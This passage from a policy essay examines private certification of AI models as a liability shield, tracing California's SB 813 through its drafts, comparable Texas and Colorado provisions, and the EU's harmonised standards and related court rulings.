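Stronger legal protection gives developers more reason to get certified, but also more reason to seek a lenient certifier. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million a year in claims over misuse. A certificate that served only as helpful evidence and reduced that cost by 5% would be worth $1 million a year, while one that blocked every claim would be worth $20 million. Now suppose one certifier requires safeguards costing $15 million a year and another requires safeguards costing $1 million. If both certificates block every claim, the developer saves $14 million a year by choosing the lenient certifier.

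Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and financial regulations gave high ratings legal value. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. A government could reduce the danger by assigning AI certifiers at random or testing a sample of certified models itself. It could also withdraw protection from every developer approved by a disgraced certifier, giving developers a reason to avoid certifiers with a bad reputation.

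Certifiers could also come to share developers' views, a problem known as regulatory capture. Very few companies build frontier models, so a certifier with five equal-paying clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. It would also recruit from the same small group of engineers as developers do, and might rely on developers for access to their models. Public regulators face some of these pressures too, but they don't lose their income when they offend a company.

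The most serious objection is that injured people would lose compensation. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is badly hurt. The patient can sue the criminal, but the criminal may be impossible to find or have no money. The patient can't sue the developer for ordinary carelessness, despite having had no part in the bargain between the developer and the state.

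Congress addressed a similar problem in 1986, when lawsuits were driving companies out of making childhood vaccines. It restricted the lawsuits but created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault. Such a fund for AI could make Ball's bargain much fairer, although the injuries an AI model might cause are harder to list than a vaccine's known side effects.

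### How California's bill lost its legal protection

California's SB 813 began as something close to Ball's plan. The state would have designated private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for renewable terms of three years. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the bill's successive versions, which offered developers less and less:

| Version | Effect of certification or audit when someone sues over harm |
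|---|---|
| First AI draft, 2025 | A defence to liability for personal injury and property damage |
| Amended draft, 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut |
| Final law, September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

The first draft went further than Ball, because its defence wasn't limited to misuse by others. If a certified chatbot's faulty advice had injured a hospital patient, the patient could have lost the case without the court considering whether the developer had been careless. The patient could also have objected that the state was letting a private body decide whether injured people could recover damages. The state's best answer would have been that the attorney general chose the certifiers, and that each had to present a plan ensuring acceptable mitigation of risk.

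The presumption would have given developers limited help, because the injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway. It would have mattered more where another rule put the burden of proof on the developer, such as when the developer had broken a safety law. It might not have affected a product liability claim, because it concerned only reasonable care.

By January 2026 the certifiers had become independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the bill would have created a state commission to designate them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model of AI governance, as the bill's source. A later version covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance, according to the California Assembly committee that examined it.

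On 24 August, legislators amended the bill to remove the commission and the state's role in writing standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM. The group still opposed the bill, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September.

#### What an assessment now does

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives an assessment very little legal effect. Developers and deployers don't have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. An IVO can't approve a model for sale, fine anyone or block a release, and designating an IVO doesn't mean the state endorses the systems it assesses. This largely removes the delegation problem, since nobody has to obey an IVO.

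An assessment can still matter in court. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the jury that it had such an audit, but the jury can still find it negligent. An injured person could also use a critical audit against the developer. The rule seems to cover audits by any auditor who follows an identified standard, so IVO designation has no special status in court. The rule also doesn't cover a state lawsuit that doesn't allege harm, such as one seeking penalties from a developer for not following its safety framework.

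The law leaves unclear which standards count because, as the Business Software Alliance pointed out, it doesn't specify who formally identifies a standard or by what process. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to consider existing standards and to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A judge may have to decide whether a document that a working group only discussed was "identified".

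The Business Software Alliance also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case someone sued them. It wanted the law to state that not having an audit can't by itself establish negligence. The final text provides only that SB 813 doesn't create liability solely because a company failed to meet an identified standard. An injured person could therefore still argue that a careful developer would have had an audit, particularly if most developers come to have them. Negligence law treats other precautions the same way, and an exemption for audits would have made little sense.

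The law requires the agency to consider whether an IVO is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies can pay the IVO market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending IVOs that misrepresent facts, have conflicts of interest or let their cybersecurity lapse. These rules address the most obvious kind of corruption, but an IVO may still hope that a lenient report will bring in more work.

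*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme "voluntary" and says it starts on 1 January. But the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs, so the first designations may be more than a year away.

#### Other state laws

California adopted a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither California law requires private developers to have an audit, but Illinois will require the largest developers to have one every year. Other states have been cautious about independent verification. Virginia chose to study it, and Connecticut chose to try a pilot.

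Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional abuses, such as designing an AI system to encourage suicide. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably qualify. Colorado's 2024 AI law included a similar defence for companies that found and fixed a violation, but the state has since dropped that defence.

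The Texas defence applies only when the state's attorney general sues under that Act. An injured person can still bring an ordinary tort claim, so the defence doesn't block compensation for victims, whereas Ball's plan or the first draft of SB 813 could have. The defence is also a much weaker incentive for a developer that mainly worries about private lawsuits.

### The European Union's harmonised standards

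The EU gives private standards legal force through a presumption of conformity. For most kinds of product, legislators write general safety requirements and the European Commission asks European standards bodies to work out the details. The Commission checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

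The AI Act uses the same system for high-risk AI. A company that sells software to rank job applicants could follow the harmonised standard on risk management instead of working out for itself what the Act's general language requires. It could also prove compliance in some other way. For certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a provider that fully applies the harmonised standards can assess its own system, while others must pay an outside body to do it.

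#### What the EU can hand over

EU law also limits delegation. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two bodies set up under Belgian private law run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the charges. In *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined administrative tasks under its supervision, but not wide discretion to make policy.

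That limit is hard to apply to AI standards because technical details can contain political choices. For example, a standard might let hiring software reject qualified women 5% more often than qualified men. Engineers can measure the difference, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable. The Commission's power to reject a standard helps to answer this objection, as agency review does in the US, but the answer is stronger if the Commission examines such choices instead of only checking that the standard covers the right topics.

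*James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016) made the Commission's role more important. An Irish builder had used crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors cracked when minerals in the stone made it swell. The builder sued the supplier for breach of contract, and the Irish courts asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the harmonised standard for the stone. The Court agreed to interpret it. It held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, partly because the Commission starts, manages and monitors the process of writing it.

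The court also held that the presumption of conformity didn't determine whether the stone was good enough under the contract. The AI Act's presumption likewise protects developers mainly against regulators. An injured patient can still sue a developer that followed a harmonised standard. The EU's product liability rules give the developer a defence only if the defect resulted from obeying a mandatory legal requirement, and harmonised standards are voluntary.

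If a standard is part of the law, the public has a strong claim to read it, but standards bodies pay for much of their work by selling copies. In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), two nonprofits asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly about toy safety. The Court of Justice held that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for keeping the standards behind a paywall. In 2023, a US appeals court similarly held that one of the nonprofits could post standards online for free if governments had made them law.

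Free access to AI standards would help small developers and the public, but publishing a test's questions makes it easier to cheat, because a developer can train its model on them. To avoid this, a standard can describe how to build and score the test while the testing laboratory keeps the questions secret.

#### Waiting for the AI standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI Act's standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered how a provider should manage quality. That month the organisations also changed their usual procedures to speed up the remaining standards.

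The delay led the Commission to propose, in November 2025, postponing the duties for high-risk systems. They would have started only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with a final date of December 2027 for most systems. Without that final date, companies that sat on the standards committees could have postponed their own legal duties by working slowly.

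Until a harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, their developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show compliance with the AI Act. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate. Following those specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, so a private body can't block the rules by failing to write them.
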